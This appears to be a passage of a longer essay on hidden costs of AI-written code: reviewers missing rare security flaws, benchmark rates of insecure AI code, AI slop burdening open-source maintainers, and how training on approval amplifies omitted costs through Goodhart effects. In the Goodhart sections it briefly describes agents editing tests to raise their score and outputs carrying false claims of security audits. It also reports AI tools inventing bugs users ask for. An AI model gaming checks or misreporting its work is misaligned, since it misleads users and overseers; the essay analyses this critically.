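Even reviewers who read the code, instead of only running it, may miss a security hole they could have found before anyone attacked it, because people tend to miss rare things they search for. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers miss a much larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews later research showing the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

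People can miss rare items far more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search images of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

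Reviewers seem to miss rare problems partly because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but target frequency still affected their searches more than reward did. Knowing that a security hole would do serious damage may therefore only partly make up for rarely seeing one.

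None of these experiments used code, and the effect may not carry over to code review. A banned item is visible in the image, whereas a security hole is often a missing check. Searchers also answer within seconds, and in one laboratory study they corrected many of their misses when they could change their last response. Some of the effect may therefore come from hasty key presses, which matter less when someone is reading a program.

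The closest evidence comes from email, which, like code, people have to read and interpret. Kaspersky, a security company, describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students sort emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried a malicious attachment. The rarer the threats, the worse the students were at spotting them. The sample was small, but code reviewers have a similar task, since most of what they read is harmless and each kind of flaw is rarer than flaws in general.

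Security holes may not be rare in AI-written code. But people adjust their search to how often they notice a target, so a reviewer who overlooks nine holes in ten, and never hears about them, could come to search as if holes were rare even when they are common.

A company could test this by planting known flaws in some of the code it gives to raters, then telling the raters whether they found each one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planting targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses in a search for letters. The benefit was greatest for the kind of letter the researchers planted most often, so practice with path traversal might not help a rater notice a badly stored password.

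### What human reviewers find

Many developers don't treat a review as a search for security holes. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in code review.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when code reviewers are told to look for security flaws. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. The code had two security flaws. It copied private user data into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four sets of instructions.

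| Instructions | Found the leak to the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems raised detection of the leak from 3% to 46% and of the weak algorithm from 21% to 61%. The probability of finding the weak algorithm therefore roughly tripled. Braz and colleagues write that detection became eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Neither checklist made a significant further difference, though both covered the two flaws.

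Participants with no security instructions most often said they missed the leak because they were concentrating on other things, such as how readable the code was, and missed the weak algorithm because they lacked knowledge. Telling reviewers to look for security problems can redirect their attention without giving them the knowledge they lack. This may be why 39% of those told to do so still missed the algorithm, which specialists consider well known to be unsafe.

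The benefit could be smaller in everyday use. Every participant reviewed code that contained two flaws, so the instruction to look for them was always justified. Raters who received the same instruction for months and usually found nothing might search less carefully. Also, 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

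Experience doesn't reliably make up for a lack of attention or knowledge. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more partly because they were more willing to report a problem.

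Adding reviewers helps if one person's discovery is enough to stop the code. Suppose three people review the registration code independently, and each has a 21% chance of finding the weak algorithm, the rate Braz and colleagues measured for reviewers given no security instructions. The chance that at least one finds it is 51%. A majority vote would lower the chance to 11%, which is worse than with a single reviewer. Majority voting would also make things worse for the wrong answers about passages.

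Reviewers may also share blind spots, which would make these figures too optimistic. Even AI reviewers seem to share them. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that all of the AI reviewers missed the same vulnerabilities more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

Several benchmarks now test both whether an AI-written program works and whether an attack on it succeeds. The difference between the results shows how much a rater can miss by checking only that a program works.

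*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the vulnerable code from each project, described what it should do without mentioning security, and asked six leading models to write a replacement. The models' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks but both worked and resisted the attack in only 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable.

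In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports files uploaded by users. The model wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code then passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the way it read uploaded files let an attacker make the program create objects the attacker chose. A rater who saw the 33 checks pass would have had good evidence that the service worked, but no evidence that it was secure.

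Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of tasks with working, secure code by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested, and barely changed how often their code worked. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose to 46.2%. The added sentence did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a program should withhold. A general request for security doesn't specify what the owner wants to keep private.

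Other benchmarks give very different rates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used feature requests that human programmers had previously met with vulnerable code. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions 57% of the time but secure ones only 11.8% of the time, and hints about possible vulnerabilities didn't solve the problem. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) cites better results for the server side of web applications, where 86% of programs worked and 56% both worked and withstood attacks. A general security reminder raised the share that did both to 66%.

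These figures don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where someone had already made a security mistake, and favoured difficult ones. A scan of ordinary code found a much lower rate. Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). Automatic scans can miss flaws and flag harmless code, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

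A flaw that a reviewer accepts can also lead to others. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had AI agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Across 20 pairs, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of secure code fell from 91% to 42%.

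When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Like the reviewers in the Java experiment, the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it until someone asked. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag safe code.

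### Changes labelled as security work

Reviewers appear to be more careful when a change is openly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by five AI agents and identified 1,293 whose main purpose was to improve security. Of the requests that had been closed, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The median time to close was 3.92 hours for security requests and 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest.

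The difference in merge rates comes mostly from size, because security requests tended to be much larger. Among requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers accepted security changes as often as other changes. Among those with long descriptions, they accepted 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. Security requests in this group also stayed open for a median of 16.5 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for others.

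This caution may not protect a project from accidental security holes. A developer who asks for a file-import service gets a pull request about importing files, and its title gives the reviewer no sign that an attacker could misuse the service. Such requests belong to the group with the seven-minute median, though the median differs widely between agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of all the requests, and its ordinary ones closed after a median of about one minute, compared with nearly 13 hours for Copilot's. The time a request stays open includes waiting, so it is only a rough guide to how carefully anyone read the code.

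### When AI searches for flaws

The expected loss from a security hole depends on whether attackers or defenders find it first. AI models have become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which helps attackers but also helps defenders find and repair them.

Suppose that attackers find and exploit a given flaw at a rate of a per year, defenders find and fix it at a rate of d, and owners retire the program at a rate of r. If these rates are constant, then:

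Chance that attackers succeed first = a / (a + d + r)

With a at 0.01, d at 0.09 and r at 0.90, the chance of a break-in is 1%, the same as for Version A of the file server. The table shows how the expected loss changes if AI makes either side, or both, ten times faster. As before, a break-in costs 5,000.

| Who becomes faster | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 50 |
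| Attackers | 9.2% | 459 |
| Defenders | 0.55% | 28 |
| Both | 5.3% | 263 |

When both sides become ten times faster, the expected loss rises more than fivefold. At the original speed, most flaws in this example disappeared with the program before anyone found them, and faster searching leaves fewer undiscovered. If nobody ever retired the program (r = 0), attackers would succeed first 10% of the time both before and after the change.

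Defenders can search the code before release, when attackers can't yet reach it, and the formula leaves out this advantage. AI reviewers and formal proofs, for example, can remove some flaws before a person is asked to approve the code. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if they also repair it without breaking the program. In *SecProbe* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can identify and repair vulnerabilities, the best agent fully succeeded in 28% of runs. Results were more favourable in *CWE-bench* (2026), where eleven agents made a total of 44 attempts at each defensive task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 230 of 250 tasks. But that result doesn't show how often a developer can expect a single attempt to succeed.

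Past experience also becomes a less reliable guide to risk as attackers get faster. A developer's 200 trouble-free functions may date from a time when a small program was rarely worth a skilled attacker's effort. If AI makes it easier to search for flaws, attackers may begin to examine programs they previously ignored, and the developer's clean record won't reflect the new risk.

### Flaws that nobody exploits

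A developer might object that attackers never exploit most flaws, so ignoring them is usually harmless. This is a good argument against treating every flaw as an emergency. A script that runs only on its owner's computer and never handles anyone else's data may contain a flaw that no attacker can reach. Attackers also have other ways in. According to 2025 Verizon figures quoted in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, attackers first gained access by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of cases, and more often by abusing login credentials.

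But a small chance of exploitation can still justify a repair, because fixing a flaw is worthwhile when the repair costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The same paper quotes IBM's estimate that the average data breach in 2025 cost $4.44 million. At that cost, a $100 repair pays for itself if it removes a 1-in-44,400 chance of a breach. For many programs, a breach would cost much less. If the most it could cost is $10,000, the same repair is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 100.

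The objection is weaker for an AI company than for one developer, because an assistant can write the same flaw for many people. If it gave each of 10,000 developers a file server with a 1% chance of a break-in, about 100 would suffer a break-in and the rest would have no reason to regret their ratings.

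## Costs passed to open-source maintainers

A developer who knows every flaw in a program and cares as much about next year as about today could still approve code that leaves other people worse off. In the formula for a rating, this developer could give full weight to their own future work and rare losses but a weight of 0 to harm to others, an externality, and the rating would still accurately reflect what they want.

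Many of the costs that AI-written code imposes on other people fall on open-source maintainers, because AI users send them more work and fewer users reward that work with attention.

### What maintainers do and how they are rewarded

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change. Much of this software comes in packages, ready-made pieces that other programs build on. Maintainers decide which changes enter a package's official version, and usually also answer questions and fix bugs. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, but a maintainer has to review it.

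Some maintainers work on open source as part of a paid job, but many are volunteers. Their rewards include reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales of paid extras, but they receive only a small part of the value they create. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. Most users never pay. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024.

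### Minutes to write, longer to check

Suppose that getting a pull request accepted is worth four hours of work to the person who sends it, perhaps because it looks good on a CV. If the change takes two hours to write, writing it is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If an AI assistant writes it in five minutes, the threshold falls to about 2%. A maintainer needs 20 minutes to review the change, and a good change saves the project 100 minutes, so reviewing it is worthwhile only when the chance that it is good is above 20%.

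In this invented example, every change that people sent before AI was worth reviewing, but people never wrote some useful ones with a 20% to 50% chance. With AI, people send those too, along with changes that have a 2% to 20% chance and take more from the project than they give back. The sender has no reason to hold these back, because someone else spends the 20 minutes reviewing them.

Even correct work can burden maintainers. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer who signs as Neil describes three pull requests in which Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in a project's code comments. The sender was presumably satisfied with Claude's work, but Neil closed all three because the changes, though correct and harmless, improved nothing that mattered. Neil suspected that the sender wanted the credit on a GitHub profile.

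### What maintainers label as slop

"AI slop" is a common name for low-value AI-generated material that people produce quickly and in bulk. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, it found 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 people. The monthly number rose from a handful in mid-2025 to 342 in May 2026, and was still 335 in July.

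Maintainers merged only 11 of these pull requests. Raskin and colleagues cite a study from before AI coding tools in which projects merged about 85%. The contrast is partly circular, since maintainers often apply the label when they reject something, so size is a more informative comparison. The typical slop pull request had one commit (a saved set of changes) and altered two files, the same as the typical pull request in the older study, so maintainers can't recognise most slop by its size.

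The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each request. Some had several reasons, and the largest group had none.

| Reason given by maintainers | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 |
| Sender's profile | 82 |
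| Duplicated another open request | 76 |
| Lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |

Someone who asks an assistant for a fix may not be able to see several of these faults when they receive the code. It can run correctly and still duplicate a pull request that another person sent yesterday, or address a problem that the maintainers are still discussing.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged requests, and two of them, Transformers and Click, supplied about 42% of the total. The count is a lower bound, because the search misses projects that close such requests without using one of the chosen terms. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of the word "slop". Better evidence of a general change comes from a study of 294 projects by Afroz and others, summarised by Raskin and colleagues. It didn't depend on labels, and found that the number of pull requests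 rose in 2025 while the share merged fell.

A survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, suggests a much larger problem. Its announcement, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, puts AI slop at 25% of incoming pull requests. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the survey covered 234 contributors and maintainers, and that those running projects with more than 50 contributors put the share at nearly a third. These maintainers also reported the fastest growth in submissions, and they now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

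These percentages combine low-quality code with AI-generated code, some of which is good, and they are estimates by people who feel overworked. But busy maintainers may not label what they close, so the survey could still be more accurate than the count of labels.

### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

Security reports are harder to ignore than pull requests, because a maintainer who dismisses a real one leaves users exposed. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, began paying rewards for such reports in 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which it paid more than $100,000. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025.

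According to Stenberg's 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, three or four members of the seven-person security team examined each report, spending between half an hour and three hours each. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. A report therefore took at least 1.5 hours of the team's time, with three people spending half an hour each. At that minimum, the team would spend about 10 hours on reports for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports were valid, and 30 hours if 5% were.

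Good presentation made the problem worse, because a long, well-written report could take hours to disprove, while the team could dismiss an obviously bad one within minutes. Confident wording can mislead raters, and here it also took up the time of experts who were not misled in the end.

curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg hoped that this would remove the incentive to send invented reports. He rejected a popular alternative, charging a small fee for each report, partly because it would deter some people who had found real flaws. By April, according to Zorz's article on the survey, he said that the slop had stopped and that curl was receiving more and more very good reports, almost all made with AI's help.

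The timing suggests that the money mattered, but other programmes that paid for reports, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no similar rise. Better AI models may also have improved the reports.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some popular projects now get hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they report.

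Part of the cause may be that AI tools tend to give users what they ask for. CyberScoop reports that they do this even when it isn't there, so a request for bugs can produce speculative reports that other people have to check. Grant Bourzikas, the security chief of the internet company Cloudflare, calls this "a reasonable bias for an exploratory tool". It is reasonable for the person exploring, who can discard a bad lead, but it makes work for the maintainer who receives one.

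Models make submissions easy to generate, so maintainers would receive more of them however the models were trained. This evidence therefore doesn't show that training on approval caused the surge. But training on users' approval does nothing to discourage submissions that waste maintainers' time.

### When AI diverts the attention that rewards maintainers

Maintainers can also lose when people use their packages without contacting them. An AI agent can choose a package, read its documentation and build a program with it, and the user may never learn the package's name. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens to the supply of packages when much of their use happens this way.

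In the model, programmers put work into developing a package before they know how good it will be. They then publish it only if the reward they expect from its users justifies the work of documenting and maintaining it. Each user chooses a package, then decides whether to use it directly or through AI.

Let v be the share of use that goes through AI. AI makes every package easier to use, which multiplies its benefit by (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between direct and AI use. AI also makes new packages cheaper to develop, because they build on old ones. But only direct users read the documentation, notice the author and perhaps become customers, so the author's reward per use falls to (1 − v) times its former level.

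The loss of reward dominates under two main assumptions: that maintainers' rewards depend entirely on direct use, and that people switch between direct and AI use more readily than between packages. The model also assumes that a few packages are far better than the rest.

Koren and colleagues prefer a θ of 3 or 4 and a σ of about 1.5, where σ measures how readily people switch between packages. The table uses their formulas with θ at 3, σ at 1.5 and v at 0.7. It compares AI use by everyone with AI use only by programmers developing packages, while other users still deal with packages directly. Each figure is relative to a world without AI, where every value is 1.

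| | Everyone uses AI | Only package developers use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use for users | 1.49 | 1 |
| Number of published packages | 0.30 | 1 |
| Average quality | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Total benefit to users | 0.64 | 1.05 |

When everyone uses AI, packages become 49% more useful to each user, but 70% of them disappear. Because users can often find a substitute, the smaller choice multiplies their benefit by 0.30^(1/1.5), or about 0.45, rather than by 0.30. Combined with the 49% gain and a further factor of 0.95, this leaves users with about 64% of their original benefit. When only developers use AI, users instead gain about 5% from better packages, because development is cheaper and its rewards are intact.

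With the same values, Koren and colleagues calculate that the reward per use can fall by at most 11% without reducing the number of programmers who develop packages. If all revenue depends on use, staying within that limit requires people using AI to contribute at least 84% as much as direct users. But users can be better off with fewer packages if each is easier to use. The model's formulas imply that users' total benefit drops below its original level only when the reward falls by more than about 45%.

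The reward for Tailwind CSS, a package for designing web pages, seems to have fallen by more than that. Its creator reported in January 2026 that traffic to its documentation was down about 40% since early 2023, although the package was more popular than ever, and that revenue was down close to 80%. Koren and colleagues also cite research on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

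The Stack Overflow study is the stronger evidence that AI replaces public discussion, because it has a comparison group. But it doesn't measure maintainers' income, and people who get a good answer from ChatGPT may have lost nothing. Tailwind is a single business whose revenue may have fallen for other reasons too. In the model, users are harmed when programmers stop publishing packages, and neither case shows that this has happened.

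The assumption about rewards is also too strong for many projects. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. A company that pays staff to maintain a package it needs will probably continue even if nobody reads the documentation, but a volunteer who depends on being noticed might stop.

Maintainers report more pull requests and bug reports, while the model predicts less contact with users. Both can happen at once because people who use a package may stop visiting its website while others, who may not use it at all, send AI-generated changes to improve their own profiles.

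Asking users to rate a program when they receive it gives an assistant no reason to correct this loss. Sending a user to a package's website would take the user's time and benefit the maintainers, so an assistant that just delivers the working program is likely to get a better rating.

### Real bugs and useful fixes

AI also gives maintainers contributions they want. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz's article on review load. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes flaws that GitHub's open-source security agent found. Such fixes create a positive externality, or benefit to outsiders, because they protect users who have never heard of the package. The requester's approval would not reflect that benefit either.

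Maintainers use AI themselves. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers used it to help vet contributions, and people who used AI said it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. METR's experiments give reason for caution about such estimates, and about one in five developers in the survey said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. But in a GitHub survey of more than 500 maintainers of leading projects, 60% wanted AI to help them sort and label issues, the bug reports and requests that users post publicly.

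Automatic checks can move some of the work back to the sender. Stenberg wrote that AI-generated pull requests had not been a problem for curl, because about 200 automated jobs test each one and nobody has to read it until it passes. A project can't screen reports of security holes this way, because someone has to find out whether each report is true.

### Limits, disclosure and checked reports

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, has begun to let maintainers restrict what they receive. In February 2026 it added a setting that turns off pull requests. In June it introduced a limit on how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once (Moraes and Wolf, 2026, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*). The limit gives contributors a reason to be selective, because a trivial request takes up a slot they could use for a better one.

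GitHub extended the idea to security reports in October. *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that GitHub limits how many private reports an account can file each day, but hasn't published the limit. Maintainers can exempt researchers they trust. The limit reduces volume without testing whether a report is correct, so it can delay a skilled researcher who has found many real flaws.

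Newcomers may lose most from these measures, because maintainers often judge a stranger's contribution by the sender's record, which newcomers don't have. One automatic filter on Transformers flags new GitHub accounts, and some projects accept contributions only from people vouched for by an existing member. According to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, GitHub now lets maintainers exempt people from its pull-request limit if they have an old enough account or enough merged changes.

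Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part, so filters based on a person's record may shut out some of the people AI has helped. Raskin and colleagues accept that the label "slop" may cover poor work by inexperienced people as well as AI-generated work. Only 4.1% of the senders they studied objected when a maintainer flagged or closed their request, but discouraged beginners may leave without objecting. Afroz and others found that merge rates fell more for one-time contributors than for others, perhaps because their work got worse or because maintainers became less willing to consider it.

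Disclosure rules are gentler. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the AI tool and model they used in an "Assisted-by" line. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) cites a survey, paid for by the software company Red Hat, in which only 35% of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions. About a tenth of projects ban them. Disclosure is hard to enforce. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of the slop pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. If maintainers are quicker to close requests that mention AI, disclosure rules will also penalise honest contributors.

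A pilot called Codename MDASH put the work of checking AI bug reports on the organisations that generated them. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), reports that a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and proposed a repair. The researchers spent about two days on each project.

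By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of the fixes to users. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a security report. At half an hour each, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 hours to read.

The pilot may be hard to extend. Its six projects were well-known packages that GitHub was already funding, and Microsoft had a commercial reason to take part because it was announcing a new version of its security model at the same time. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time. Proposed fixes help, and *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Anthropic's free scanner for open-source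 projects also supplies them. But a maintainer still has to check each one.

Koren and colleagues suggest a different remedy for lost attention. AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often the companies' tools use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. The tools already identify the packages they load, so measuring use would take little extra work. But the companies would have to agree to pay, and popular packages don't always need the money.

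### Whose ratings would have to count

Training could reflect the work of reviewing a contribution only if the rating came from the maintainer who received it. Maintainers hired as annotators might notice more faults than other annotators, but they would be no more affected by them.

Maintainers already leave a public record of their judgments when they merge, close or label a pull request. An AI company could connect that record to its agent's work and give a lower score to an output that the user liked but the maintainer rejected. But the record shows little about why a maintainer rejected something. A maintainer may close a request because the code is wrong, the project bans AI or they have no time to read it. Neil rejected corrections that contained no errors, so an assistant would need to learn to advise against sending them, rather than to write them differently.

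Asking maintainers directly would be more useful. In a comment on LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, someone who uses AI to find bugs describes adapting the reports to what maintainers request, for example by turning them into lists of actionable items. The commenter also agreed to start asking maintainers which kinds of bug were too insignificant to report. This affects only one person's use of a tool, but a company could collect the same information across many projects and use it in training.

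Lost attention is harder to include in the score, because the maintainer never sees the conversation in which an assistant used the package and so has no output to rate. A single use also has almost no effect on the maintainer's income. A company would have to estimate the loss from records of package use and add it to the score, or pay the maintainer and leave the user's rating unchanged.

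## How training on approval makes the omissions larger

A developer who prefers the vulnerable file server to the safe one makes a single mistake, but an assistant trained on that preference becomes more likely to write vulnerable file servers for other people. Training also searches a huge range of possible outputs for those with the highest scores. An output can score high because it is good or because the rating is wrong, and a wider search finds more outputs of both kinds.

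### Choosing the best-rated output

The simplest search generates several outputs and keeps the highest-rated one. Suppose each rating is the output's quality plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated of 16 outputs scores about 2.5 above average.

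Half of that 2.5 is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are both normal, quality accounts for this share of a rating's distance from the average:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the share is one half, so the winner is only 1.25 better than average, even though the errors average zero across all the outputs.

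| Outputs compared | Winner's rating | Winner's quality | Quality of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing the highest-rated output from a larger set yields a better output on average, but also inflates its rating more. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable, because selecting on any imperfect measure also selects for its errors. With errors like these, comparing more outputs never makes the chosen one worse on average, but improves it less than the ratings suggest.

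Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. For example, 1 output in 100 might contain a trick that adds 10 points to its rating and nothing to its quality, such as a false claim that the program has passed a security audit. Among 16 outputs, there is a 15% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the highest-rated output has an average quality of 1.07. Among 100 outputs, the chance rises to 63% and the average quality of the highest-rated output falls to 0.77. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

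A firm limit on rating errors would rule this out. If no rating could be wrong by more than 1 point, the best-rated output would be at most 2 points worse than the best one. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error that is small on tested examples may be much larger on the behaviour that optimisation leads to. For example, a company that checks its raters on ordinary code doesn't learn how wrong they would be about code from a model trained to impress them.

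### When a measure stops tracking the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other Goodhart effects. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where it was a good guide. For example, code with more error handling is often more careful, so a reward model may learn to favour error handling. Training could then produce programs that catch every error and carry on with wrong numbers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

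In causal Goodhart, changing the measure doesn't change the goal. If careful programmers tend to write more comments, comments are a fair sign of care, but an assistant can add comments without taking any more care over the code.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, curl received invented bug reports while it paid for reports. A coding agent can produce a similar result if it can edit the tests that determine its score.

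### Random and systematic neglect

When the choices that cause an omitted cost also make the output look better, training on approval increases that cost. Omission alone doesn't have this effect. If security holes are equally common in highly rated and poorly rated code, choosing the best-rated code leaves their frequency unchanged.

Suppose the rating measures visible quality exactly, again with a variance of 1, and each extra point of visible quality adds c points of unseen cost. Choosing the best of 16 then raises visible quality by 1.77 and changes the true value by 1.77 × (1 − c). The true value rises by 0.88 if c is 0.5 and falls by 0.88 if c is 1.5. In the second case, choosing the best of 1,000 increases the loss to 1.62. For the two file servers, c is 9, because Version A's immediate benefit is 10 higher than Version B's and its costs are 90 higher. But if tidier code also tends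 to be safer, c is negative, and training on appearance alone would improve security.

Raters' mistakes cancel out over many ratings only if the mistakes are random. If raters choose the better of two outputs just 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula still scores that output higher, by ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. But if 95% of raters prefer Version A, the worse program, because they overlook its flaw, its score will be higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

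### When visible and hidden qualities compete

Training on approval does the most damage when an assistant can look better only by taking effort from something nobody rates. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing all of them indefinitely. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

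The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its true value is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each further point of an attribute takes more resources than the last. The same limit can describe a program whose rating covers its features and polish but omits its security and how easy it is to maintain.

| Features and finish (each) | Security and maintainability (each) | Rating | True value |
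|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rating and the true value rise together at first, because the program begins with too few features. Once all four qualities reach 5, raising the rating further lowers the true value. The last step has by far the worst trade-off, raising the rating by 0.14 and lowering the true value by almost 2. A company that tracked only the rating would see a slight improvement.

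The loss is limited in this example because no quality can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem is that complete optimisation of an incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

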